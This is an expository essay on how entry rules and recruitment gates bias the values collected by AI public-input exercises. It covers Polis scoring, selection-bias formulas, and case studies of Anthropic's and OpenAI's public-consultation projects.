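# How the rules for taking part shape the values that AI public-input exercises collect

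## What these exercises are, and the gates that decide who takes part

A value-elicitation exercise is any organised attempt to collect people's views on how an AI system should behave, for use in designing, training or governing it. AI companies, governments, charities and volunteer groups all run these exercises. They range from online votes that take a few minutes to citizens' assemblies, in which a few dozen residents spend several weekends studying a question and writing recommendations. Organisers usually want to learn the views of a much larger group, called the target population, such as the adults of a country or the residents of a county.

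Most of the target population never takes part. Every exercise has rules and burdens that determine who does, and each of these is a gate, whether or not the organisers intended it as one. A gate only reduces the number of participants if the people it keeps out think much like those it lets in, but if they think differently, the values collected will differ from those the organisers set out to collect.

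### How public input reaches a model

Most chatbots learn partly from comparisons of answers, through a method that engineers call reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater, usually paid, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices and uses them to build a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score r. A common way to set the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, under which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

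P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If one answer scores one point higher than another, raters prefer it about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Each answer gets a single score, so if 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, the reward model ranks A higher and does not record the minority's preference separately. A different mix of raters could reverse the order.

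Constitutional training replaces many of those human choices with a written list of principles, called the constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used this method to train a model on principles that came from about a thousand American adults. Each principle is an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A language model picks whichever of two answers fits the principle better, and its choices are used in place of a human rater's. Huang and colleagues still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness. A participant's view can affect the model through the constitution only if somebody turned it into a statement and that statement was kept at every stage of selection for the final list.

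The public can also advise the people who write the rules. In 2026, Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, convened an assembly of residents on how the county government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county council recognised the work in July (Richmond, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, 2026), and officials will decide what happens next.

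The kind of input people give does not always show how it will affect a model. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of at least five prompts, which looks like ordinary rater work. But the researchers used the rankings to find where people disagreed with the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. They drafted changes and sent them to internal review, where company staff made the final decisions, adopting some changes, deferring others and setting the rest aside. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so a changed sentence can end up shaping a model.

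Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the public could also have a say much earlier, in whether to build a system at all, what data to collect, how to label it and what objective to train for. They treat who takes part at each of these points as a further decision.

### How Polis works

Many exercises, including the one by Huang and colleagues, use Polis, an open-source website from 2012 for collecting opinions. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who developed it, describe the method in *Polis*. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) is the fullest record of its use, with data from 271 Polis conversations and a close analysis of 119 of them.

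The organiser, or convener, describes the topic and writes some opening statements, typically about 23. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to a statement, but they can write a new one of up to 140 characters. Others then vote on it, either immediately or after a moderator approves it.

Participants do not choose which statement comes next. The software draws it at random, with a weight for each statement:

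weight = [ a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5)) ]²

Here a is the estimated share of voters who agree, p the share who pass, E a measure of how strongly the statement separates people, and S the number of votes so far. The last term gives new statements a head start. The first term strongly favours popular ones. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, with E held equal, a statement that everyone accepted carries 121 times the weight of one that everyone rejected. Early voters therefore influence which statements later participants see. This does not hold for every conversation, since the software drew statements with equal weight until January 2018 and, because of a bug, again from March 2025 to July 2026.

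The votes go into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Much of the table stays empty because a large group produces more statements than any one person can realistically judge, as Grossi (2026) explains in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops participants who cast fewer than seven votes because they would otherwise bunch together in the middle.

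The next step is to map the participants. With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Principal components analysis finds the direction in which those points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. These two directions become the axes of a flat map, which leaves out much of the variation in votes. In a well-known 2015 conversation about whether Taiwan should allow Uber, the first axis captured 22% of that variation and the second 6.2%.

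The software then sorts the points into groups by k-means clustering. It places centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the cleanest separation. One group is not an option, so the software divides even a fairly united public. Of 114 conversations with a recorded number of groups, 85 had two. Gelauff recomputed the number from the final votes and got the reported number in only 70 of 112 cases, which is a good reason to treat the groups as a rough summary and not as real factions.

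Finally, Polis scores each statement for group-aware consensus. For a statement s,

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over all groups g

where P(agree | g, s) = (1 + agree votes in g) / (2 + all votes in g). The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. Take two groups that each cast 100 votes. If 90 people in one and 40 in the other agree, the score is 0.89 × 0.40, or 0.36. If 65 agree in each, the total number of agreeing votes is the same but the score is 0.42. Small and colleagues intend this as protection against a tyranny of the majority.

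The protection covers only people who got in. A group of 50 counts as much as a group of 5,000, so a gate that excludes some of a group's members has little effect on the score as long as enough typical members remain for the software to find the group. But a gate that excludes the whole group can make a disputed statement look like common ground. Suppose three groups agree with a statement at rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The score is 0.16. Without the third group, it is 0.81.

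### Five gates

A fee gate admits only people who pay. For example, a professional society would be using a fee gate if it polled only its dues-paying members on how a chatbot should give medical advice. AI projects commonly pay participants instead. The raters who compared models for Huang and colleagues earned at least $15.50 an hour.

The Snohomish assembly used sortition, which means choosing participants by lottery, usually from volunteers who answered a random invitation. New America says the assembly had 40 randomly selected residents, while *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (Sanford, 2026) reports that 29 met.

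With an invitation gate, the organisers or a firm they hire decide whom to approach. For the Uber conversation, facilitators invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, then bought Facebook advertisements to reach people in a wider range of places and a better balance of men and women.

A reputation threshold requires people to have a record of approved work or ratings before they can take part or gain full rights. Huang and colleagues used something close to it when they modified Polis so that participants had to cast 30 votes, or vote on every available statement if there were fewer than 30, before adding their own.

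Open comment lets in anyone who turns up, but it still selects participants because people decide for themselves whether to take part. vTaiwan, a volunteer group that runs public consultations in Taiwan, held one on AI regulation in December 2024. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, a 2025 paper, reports that 104 people voted on Polis and 44 "self-invited" people came to a workshop in Taipei.

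Few exercises rely on a single gate. Huang and colleagues combined a survey company's panel, a screening question, the 30-vote rule, moderation and a consensus cut-off. The Snohomish exercise chose people by lottery and required them to have three weekends free.

### Where people drop out

Marta, a hypothetical 58-year-old care worker, works nights and reads Spanish more easily than English. Her county is about to consult residents on AI, first through Polis and then through an assembly.

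She has to hear about the exercise, and Gelauff notes that the convener effectively controls this by choosing where to advertise and when to send reminders. In half of the 119 conversations, the main voting period lasted about 11 days or less, which left little time for word to spread.

Then Marta has to be eligible. OpenAI required its participants to read English, although they could write their reasons in their own language, and it acknowledges that the English requirement biased the selection. If Marta's English is good enough, she still has to agree to take part. The Snohomish assembly took more than 1,000 hours of collective work, or more than 25 hours for each of its 40 members. A night worker may well decline that and settle for the online vote.

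Marta may be screened before she can take part. Huang and colleagues turned away people who weren't familiar with generative AI, asking whether they had read news articles about it or discussed it with family and friends. If Marta passes, she must cast at least seven votes to be placed on the map, unless she runs out of statements to vote on. The median participant in Gelauff's data cast 28 votes in about four minutes, but at least a quarter cast six or fewer in their first session, and only about 8.5% can be shown to have returned for a second. In the Uber conversation, close to 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 remained after moderation and the seven-vote rule.

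Marta might also write a statement, as about 16% of participants do. Across 112 conversations, moderators rejected about 45% of roughly 37,000 statements from participants. A few very large conversations push that figure up. The median rejection rate was 30% in conversations where moderators kept admitting new statements and 14% in those where participants could get through every statement. Polis does not tell authors whether their statements were accepted or rejected.

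Losses compound across stages, so one group can end up far less likely to get through even if no single stage looks especially unfair. In an invented example, each of the five stages before moderation loses a third of people in Marta's position and a tenth of everyone else. About 13% of the first group gets through, compared with 59% of the second.

Several of Marta's obstacles would not appear in any list of entry rules: language, internet access, free time, and enough interest in AI to take part. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* reports that vTaiwan's organisers found most people at their events were between 20 and 40, highly educated and comfortable with digital tools. The organisers added online access so that people from other cities and backgrounds could join, which helps with distance but not with a poor internet connection. Screen design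 can also affect who takes part. Small and colleagues observe that the full opinion map engages younger, more educated and more technically minded audiences and puts others off.

### Why organisers use gates

Without filtering, an open exercise fills up with unusable material. Huang and colleagues found that their 30-vote rule reduced duplicate and nonsense statements. Moderators of the Uber conversation cut nearly 200 comments to 98 by removing those that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, partly to save participants' time. Gelauff's data give this kind of moderation some support. Voters had passed on rejected statements more often than on comparable ones, by 6.7 percentage points, but had not clearly disagreed with them more, so moderators seem mostly to have removed statements that voters found confusing or irrelevant. That evidence covers only statements that received at least ten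 votes before moderators removed them. Small and colleagues concede that moderation can introduce bias and that Polis depends on benevolent moderators.

Fraud is another worry. Polis recognises people by a browser cookie, so anyone who clears it can vote again as a new person. Gelauff excluded two conversations over doubts about the integrity of the votes. A login or a lottery makes cheating harder, but a login also deters people who would rather not identify themselves.

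Cost also limits who takes part. The Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC (2023), an Australian research centre, says that involving large and diverse communities in productive discussion is difficult, costly and time-consuming. vTaiwan has five to seven active volunteers and draws about 50 people to an event.

Organisers also want participants to understand the question. Huang and colleagues added their familiarity screen after a pilot without it produced poor data, despite other attempts to educate people about the topic. They recommend more teaching for communities that have seen little of generative AI. An assembly provides that teaching, but it takes place over weekends, when Marta is not free.

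## What theory predicts: how a gate shifts the result

A gate distorts a result only relative to the group whose views the organisers wanted. Somebody has to name that target population before anyone can say that too many enthusiasts or too few night workers took part.

### Whose views count

An AI developer might want the views of its users, the citizens of one country, everyone its system affects, or people who know the subject. The same participants can be a fair sample of one of these groups and a skewed sample of another. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Delphi-Facebook, a very large American health survey, invited random samples of active Facebook users, a sensible way to study Facebook users. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) reports that people with no more than a high-school education were 21% of the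 weighted sample but 39% of US adults.

Lotteries have the same problem. Ancient Athens filled its Council of 500 by lot from citizens who had put their names forward, as the political scientist James Fishkin (2019) recounts in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*. Even if the draw was fair among those citizens, it excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners, who had no vote in Athens.

Users know the system best and are easy for a developer to reach, but consulting only them leaves out people who avoid the system and people it affects indirectly. A county could use a chatbot to sort the benefits claim of someone who has never opened one. Citizens are the natural choice for a government that answers to them, though a model sold worldwide also affects people elsewhere. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, which can mean the public at large. They accept that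 some groups may deserve more weight in some decisions, and want the weights set democratically. A deliberative council with expert advice is one way they suggest to do this, though someone would still have to choose its members.

Some organisers never decide which population their exercise should represent. In 2006, about 170,000 people completed 21minuten.nl, a Dutch web survey about the country's problems. Bethlehem (2009) points out in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* that the survey had no defined target population, because anyone could take part.

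### Equal voices or expert ones

The older argument for including everyone equally is about results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill held that giving each person a share of power makes decisions more responsive to their interests. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines a different argument, based on legitimacy. Reasonable people disagree about what is right and nobody can prove who is correct, so a developer can't justify a rule just by saying it is correct. On the democratic view, giving everyone affected a say makes up for the missing proof. Suppose an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat. If people have no practical way to shop without it, whoever wrote its rules has coerced the meat eaters and needs a justification that they had some part in.

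Steingrüber and Baum reply that the coercion disappears if people can easily switch to another assistant, so competition might solve the problem without a vote. They also note that a democratic procedure itself rests on values, such as equality, that some of those affected may reject. And what everyone can agree on may be too little to regulate an AI system effectively.

Advocates of democracy sometimes add that large groups are good at finding the right answer. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this under strict conditions. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. As Steingrüber and Baum observe, experts could use the same theorem to support a vote among themselves. The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists, which is in tension with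 an argument that began from uncertainty about whether one does.

Mill was on both sides of this dispute, since he also wanted extra votes for the highly educated. Supporters of weighting expertise argue that some people judge difficult questions better than others, and that rules binding everybody should draw on the best available judgement. They can also answer the worry about moral disagreement with a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", under which an expert panel weights each moral theory by how likely it is to be correct, then picks the option with the highest weighted score. Suppose a theory with 60% weight scores option A at 10 and option B at 0, while a theory with 40% weight scores them at 0 and 20. Option A gets 6 and option B gets 8, so the panel picks B even though the likelier theory prefers A.

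The usual reply is the demographic objection, which holds that education and other marks of expertise are unevenly spread, so weighting them gives more power to already advantaged groups. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* argues that some forms of expert rule escape the objection and that, for the rest, the objection's claim about bad consequences depends on questionable empirical assumptions. Researchers can test part of this in a value-elicitation exercise by checking whether people who pass a knowledge screen, such as the familiarity question that Huang and colleagues asked, want different things from people who fail it.

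Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture, at least for some uses. That seems right to me only in that the two kinds of input help with different questions. Knowledge helps in judging whether a rule would work, but much less in judging whether people want what it would achieve.

Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutional training all fail to justify a model's answers on questions where people reasonably disagree. Steingrüber and Baum think this criticism is misplaced, because these methods put values into a model but don't determine whose values to use.

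### The selection identity

Once the organisers have named a target population, a short piece of algebra gives the error that a gate introduces. Let q be a person's chance of taking part, and let y be 1 if that person backs a proposed rule and 0 otherwise. The sum of q over the whole population is the expected number of participants, and the sum of q × y is the expected number of participants who back the rule. In a large population, then,

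measured support = average of (q × y) / average of q

True support is the average of y. Subtracting it from both sides gives

measured support − true support = [average of (q × y) − (average of q) × (average of y)] / average of q

The part in square brackets is the covariance of q and y. It is positive if supporters of the rule are likelier than opponents to take part, negative if they are less likely, and zero if taking part has nothing to do with opinion. So

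measured support − true support = Cov(q, y) / average of q

Bethlehem gives the same result for web surveys, and it holds for scores on any scale as well as for yes-or-no questions.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 30% are AI enthusiasts. Most enthusiasts support the rule, most other people don't, and enthusiasts are four times as likely to take part.

| | People | Back the rule | Take part | Participants | Participants who back the rule |
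|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 300 | 80% | 20% | 60 | 48 |
| Everyone else | 700 | 40% | 5% | 35 | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 52% | 9.5% | 95 | 62 |

Measured support is 62 out of 95, or about 65%, while true support is 52%. The identity gives the same gap. The covariance is 0.062 − 0.095 × 0.52 = 0.0126, and dividing by 0.095 gives 0.133, or 13 percentage points.

Enthusiasts are 30% of the population but 63% of participants, an excess of 33 points, and their support for the rule is 40 points higher than everyone else's. Multiplying 0.33 by 0.40 gives the 13-point error. The same gate would cause no error on a rule that both groups supported equally, so an exercise can be accurate on one question and badly wrong on the next. If 63% of a company's users were enthusiasts and both groups held these same views, 65% would be the correct figure for its users.

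Low participation does not by itself make a result wrong, but it allows a larger error. If true support is 52% and 70% of people take part, measured support must fall between 31% and 74%. If only 9.5% take part, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. Bethlehem calculates that the worst possible bias in 21minuten.nl, which reached about 1.3% of Dutch adults, was 13 times that of an official survey with a 70% response rate.

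### Why more participants and age quotas don't fix it

If the exercise runs in a town of 10,000 people, 950 take part, compared with 950,000 in a country of 10 million, and the result is 65% in both. The usual margin of error shrinks from about 3 points to 0.1, so the same wrong result looks far more precise in the larger exercise. A random sample of 14 people would have the same typical error as either exercise.

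The statistician Xiao-Li Meng has an equivalent formula that shows why random samples escape this:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the number of participants, σ the spread of opinion, and ρ the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that random sampling keeps ρ to roughly 1/√N, but that other samples have no such guarantee. In the country of 10 million, that would be about 0.0003, compared with the example's ρ of 0.086.

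Bradley and colleagues had a rare chance to measure this because official records showed how many American adults had received a COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021, Delphi-Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high, and an Axios-Ipsos panel, with about 1,000, was 4 points too high. Bradley and colleagues estimated that Delphi-Facebook's April data were less accurate than a random sample of 10 people. The official records had errors too, but the pattern held when the researchers assumed the records were off by 5% and 10%. Two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked also gave inaccurate estimates, so small surveys aren't automatically better.

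Extra participants help if they come disproportionately from the missing group. Suppose outreach raises both participation rates by ten points, to 30% and 15%. Measured support falls to about 58%, because enthusiasts are now only twice as likely to take part.

An age quota is a more common remedy. If enthusiasts are equally common at every age, and at every age are four times as likely as others to take part, then 63% of participants in each age band are enthusiasts and 65% back the rule. A quota that matches the group to the population on age therefore leaves the result at 65%. If enthusiasts were much more common among young people, the quota would remove part of the error.

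### When reweighting works

Organisers can also correct the result afterwards by counting some participants more than others. In the example, they would give each enthusiast a weight of 0.475 (30% divided by 63%) and everyone else a weight of 1.9 (70% divided by 37%). Weighted support is then 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 40% = 52%.

Weighting works here because, among both enthusiasts and everyone else, the people who took part have the same mix of views as those who didn't. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random". Suppose instead that non-enthusiasts who support the rule are twice as likely to take part as those who oppose it. If 5% of non-enthusiasts still take part overall, measured support among them rises from 40% to 57%, and unweighted support among all participants rises to about 72%. Weighting lowers the overall figure to 64%, which is still 12 points too high even though enthusiasts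 now count for the right share.

They also need to know how many enthusiasts the population contains, and no census records this. Some survey firms estimate how common such traits are from a smaller random survey. Bethlehem shows that the precision of the result then depends largely on the small survey, so the large online sample adds little. Weighting also reduces precision. In the town exercise, 950 weighted participants give about as much precision as 645 unweighted ones.

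Weighting can't correct for a group that the gate excluded entirely. The error is the excluded group's share of the population multiplied by the difference in opinion between that group and everyone else. If a fifth of residents can't read English, and their support is ten points lower than everyone else's, excluding them raises measured support by two points.

The vaccine surveys suggest that recruitment matters at least as much as weighting. Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race, but its estimate was still far off. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos panel using only age and gender, the cruder variables that Delphi-Facebook used. The panel then overestimated uptake by 2 points, compared with 11 for Delphi-Facebook. Ipsos recruits by post and supplies tablets to people without home internet. Dropping just 21 of these offline respondents raised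 the estimate by half a point.

### How a small shift can change a constitution

A 13-point error in a poll at least appears in the reported figure, whereas a cut-off can turn a shift in agreement into a decision to keep or discard a principle. Huang and colleagues, for instance, set their cut-off at a group-aware consensus score of 0.723.

Suppose a statement has 90% agreement in one opinion group and 70% in another. Its score, ignoring Polis's small correction for low vote counts, is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, so it fails. Then suppose a gate keeps out half of the people in the second group who don't agree. Of every 100 people in that group, 70 who agree and 15 who don't would remain, so agreement rises to 70/85, or about 82%. The score becomes 0.74 and the statement passes, as it would if the gate kept out only 13 of the 30 who don't agree.

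Multiplying across groups protects minorities, but it also makes the score sensitive to a few absences from a small group. If the first group has 900 people and the second has 100, those 15 missing people are 1.5% of the total. Overall agreement barely changes, from 88% to 89%, yet the principle now goes into the constitution. The example assumes the software would still find the same two groups, which it might not.

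### Equality, participation and deliberation

Ideally, a gate would avoid all this and also give people time to think. Fishkin argues that reformers keep facing an apparently forced choice between political equality and deliberation. In the fuller version of the argument, which adds mass participation, familiar institutions can deliver any two of the three only by sacrificing the third.

A random sample that meets to deliberate gives everyone an equal chance of selection, but most people never take part. Letting anyone join the deliberation brings in more people, but those willing to give up the time are unlikely to resemble the rest. A mass vote can include nearly everyone on equal terms, but people have little reason to study the question when each has one vote among millions. To avoid these tradeoffs, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed Deliberation Day, an as yet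 untried national holiday on which the government would pay everyone to deliberate locally.

Deliberation also changes what an exercise measures. In a 2011 event in Japan, support for privatising pensions fell from 69% before the discussion to 29% after. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving deliberating groups the power to decide, because everyone else would have to defer to conclusions they may not share. Fishkin answers that the alternative is to follow opinions formed from headlines, and that participants' reasons for changing their minds can be made public.

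A gate should be judged by comparing participants with the public before they deliberate, because a difference measured afterwards could come from who took part or from what they learned. Fishkin wants the comparison to cover attitudes as well as demographics. The age quota shows why, since a group can match the census perfectly and still start 13 points away from the public.

### Which way each gate should lean

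We can use the identity to predict which way a gate will shift the result once we know who gets through it more easily and what they tend to think. These predictions are hypotheses to test against the evidence.

A fee should favour people with money and people who care strongly about the subject. If a fee halved participation among the enthusiasts in the example and cut it by 90% among everyone else, measured support would reach 76%. Offering participants payment should have the opposite effect, because it gives people with little interest in AI a reason to take part. It may also over-represent people for whom the sum is worth the time.

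Sortition gives everyone an equal chance of being invited, but people still decide whether to accept. If enthusiasts accept 20% of the time and others 5%, a random mailing produces the same result as an open poll, with 65% of volunteers backing the rule. Quotas in the final draw correct this only for the traits they cover and traits correlated with them. Panels chosen by lottery should therefore resemble the public closely in age and sex, but otherwise over-represent people who are interested and available. The size of this bias depends on how many people decline.

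The effect of invitations is harder to predict because it depends on who is invited. Organisers who invite people they already know will probably hear views close to their own. Those who seek out missing groups, as the facilitators of Taiwan's Uber conversation tried to do, could collect views closer to the public's than a lottery that most people ignore would.

A reputation threshold should leave only people with the time to build up a record. If approval depends on agreeing with earlier answers, the threshold should also remove dissenters and make opinion look more united than it is, which could push statements over a consensus cut-off.

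Open comment should produce the largest errors, and their direction should be the least stable, because participation is low and either side can mobilise. Bethlehem describes a Dutch book prize in 2005 that let the public vote online for any book. More than 90,000 people voted, and 72% of them chose a new Bible translation that wasn't among the nominees, after a campaign by Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper. None of this broke the rules. An open consultation on AI could lean towards enthusiasts one month and opponents the next, depending on who had organised.

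## Who took part in the exercises run by AI developers

AI companies that consult the public usually publish some account of how they recruited people. In each of these case reports, the organisers describe a single exercise, with no comparison group. The reports show what conditions people had to meet to take part, and in a few, the organisers also describe what they noticed about the people who met them.

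### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic's chatbot Claude relied on a constitution that the company's employees had compiled. That year, Anthropic asked the public to help write another. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that had recently created a programme of consultations called Alignment Assemblies, as CIP recounts in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*.

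Huang and colleagues considered several ways to find participants, including social media advertisements, newspaper opinion pieces, their own contacts, and groups such as Black in AI, whose members could have brought in others. They instead hired a survey company, PureSpectrum, which recruited 1,002 American adults. They aimed to match the adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but did not include race because PureSpectrum's tools for tracking demographics did not cover it.

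The familiarity screen consisted of two multiple-choice questions. One asked what people had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and the options were the economy, generative AI or ChatGPT, TikTok, the 2024 elections, and none of these. The other asked what news articles they had read in the last four months, and listed AI alongside subjects such as food and music. The wording did not reveal which answers would qualify. The appendix to the paper by Huang and colleagues shows that people had to have both discussed AI and read about it, although the main text could leave the impression that either was enough.

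In the pilots without this screen, people submitted spam and off-topic statements. One began "The first time you have a chance at the top" and went on to mention going on vacation. That looks more like someone filling in a box to reach the next page than someone who knows little about AI giving an opinion. If so, a simple attention check might have kept such answers out and let in attentive people who didn't follow AI news. The pilots also went badly when participants saw no example statements. The final version had both examples and a screen, and Huang and colleagues do not separate their effects.

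Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen "would not overly bias the resulting sample", because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. But the screen was much harder to pass than that. Someone who had only seen the name once would count towards the 58% but probably fail the screen, as would someone who used ChatGPT every day but hadn't talked about it with family or friends that month. The title of the Pew Research Center article they cite for the figure includes the words "but few have tried it". They give no pass rate, so the share of Americans who would have passed could be far below 58%, although awareness of ChatGPT may also have grown after March.

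By the earlier formula for an excluded group, even a pass rate of 58% would have left an error of several points if people who failed the screen thought differently from those who passed.

| Share of adults who would pass | Error if the two groups differ by 10 points | Error if they differ by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 4.2 points | 8.4 points |
| 40% | 6 points | 12 points |
| 20% | 8 points | 16 points |

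The demographic quotas can't remove this error, since participants of every age had to pass the same screen.

### Small errors at the cut-off

Errors of this size would matter because the cut-off for the constitution fell near the middle of the ranked statements. The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then accepted public statements in order of group-aware consensus until they also had 95 ideas. The cut-off of 0.723 was the score of the last statement accepted, rather than a level of consensus the organisers had chosen as sensible.

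The median statement scored 0.70. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement equally popular in both needed about 85% agreement in each to pass, since 0.85 × 0.85 is 0.72. Such a statement would get the median score with just under 84%. A rule for taking part that shifted agreement by a point or two could therefore have changed whether many statements passed. Chance could have had the same effect, because participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of at most 139 per surviving statement, and a random sample of that size has a typical error of about three points.

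Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. They scored each statement as 1 minus the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing, so 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split. The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if 80% agreed, 5% disagreed and the rest passed. They suggest that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides. It might, but the participants had all recently read and talked about the same subject, and an entry rule that keeps out dissenters also produces high agreement.

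### Whose statements reached the constitution

Participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which moderation removed about three quarters, leaving 275. The share removed across the Polis conversations that Gelauff studied was 45%. Many of the removed statements were duplicates or nonsense, and the moderators rewrote some badly phrased ones so that they could keep them. But the Collective Intelligence Project, which did the moderating alone, also removed ideas that it considered technically infeasible or more about product features than values. Huang and colleagues report that one rejected statement was that AI "should be restricted from those with a criminal record". That is a view about who should have access to AI, even if a chatbot's constitution can't put it into effect. Huang and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions.

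Participants cast about 38 votes each, not far above the 30 they needed before they could write statements of their own. (The published average of 34 is the number of votes per statement.) People with less time or patience therefore probably had less influence over what others voted on.

The organisers' own statements faced no such hurdle. They supplied 21 to start the conversation, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think these made little difference to the result because participants added so many more. Yet at least four of the seven reappear almost word for word in the public constitution:

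- avoiding threats and aggression
- refusing to endorse torture, slavery or cruelty
- respecting a list of human rights
- not threatening humanity

Huang and colleagues found that the public constitution and Anthropic's own shared roughly half their concepts. Participants did vote for Anthropic's ideas, so the agreement was real, but part of the overlap exists because those ideas were included from the start.

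The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. It left out two opposed statements, one favouring the common good over individual rights and the other individual liberty over collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both opinion groups.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The one trained on principles that members of the public chose relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, including age, religion and disability. But its answers to opinion survey questions were less similar to Americans' answers than the other model's were, scoring two to three points lower for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more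 often declined to give an opinion.

### Online recruits and optimism about AI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, instead paid outside teams in 2023 to experiment with public input. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the company received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and gave 10 teams $100,000 each. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the teams.

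Some of the teams noticed that people they recruited online leaned optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of how AI models behave. The earlier example of AI enthusiasts showed the same pattern, with measured support coming out too high. The teams' observation is the most direct evidence in the developers' records that a gate changed the values collected, but OpenAI does not say how many teams looked for the pattern, how large it was, or whom they compared the online recruits with.

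Most teams also had serious difficulty recruiting people with little access to digital technology, partly because the recruitment platforms didn't reach them. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, held discussions online and in person, and found that readily available speech recognition tools performed poorly on languages such as Tagalog and Hiligaynon. An organiser who relied on the automatic transcripts would miss more of what these participants said than of what English speakers said. Another team, Ubuntu-AI, tried to widen access by building a platform that pays African creative workers to contribute material about their own designs and backgrounds.

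A team called Collective Dialogues developed policy guidelines with American participants, and every guideline had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But each session included a few people who felt strongly that an AI assistant should never refuse certain questions. If recruitment had missed these people, agreement would have been higher in all three political groups, and a breakdown by party would not have shown that they were missing.

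Many teams also found that opinion could change from one day to the next. This makes it harder to measure the effect of a participation rule by comparing two exercises. If one group answers in March and another in June, some of the difference in their answers may come from the news rather than the rule.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

After the grants, OpenAI set up its own team to collect public input, and the team's 2025 study was much more selective about who could take part. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India, Kenya and Japan. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, but Americans' share of the participants was about eight times their share of the world's population. The imbalance would be smaller if the participants were compared with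 the users of an American product.

OpenAI attributes selection bias to the English requirement and to "other criteria" that it does not name. It also lists the choice of prompts as a limitation. Its researchers chose the prompts in advance and language models wrote the answers, so participants could only rank the answers they were given.

The main result, that people agreed with the Model Spec about 80% of the time, measures how often participants' rankings agreed with those of a reasoning model that OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker. OpenAI gave the model the Model Spec and had it rank the same four answers as the participants, who did not read the document themselves. OpenAI notes that the ranker had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. If the people behind that earlier data had met similar requirements to take part,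 some of the agreement could come from similarities between them and the participants.

When participants and the ranker disagreed, it was often about political content, sexual or graphic material, or criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Attitudes to such material vary a good deal between countries and religions, so including people who don't read English could plausibly have moved the average, though we can't tell from the study in which direction.

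A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked at the reasons behind the rankings. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. For each prompt, the researchers produced a full list of usable criteria and a core list of up to four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict. They warn that the core list often reflects the dominant views among participants.

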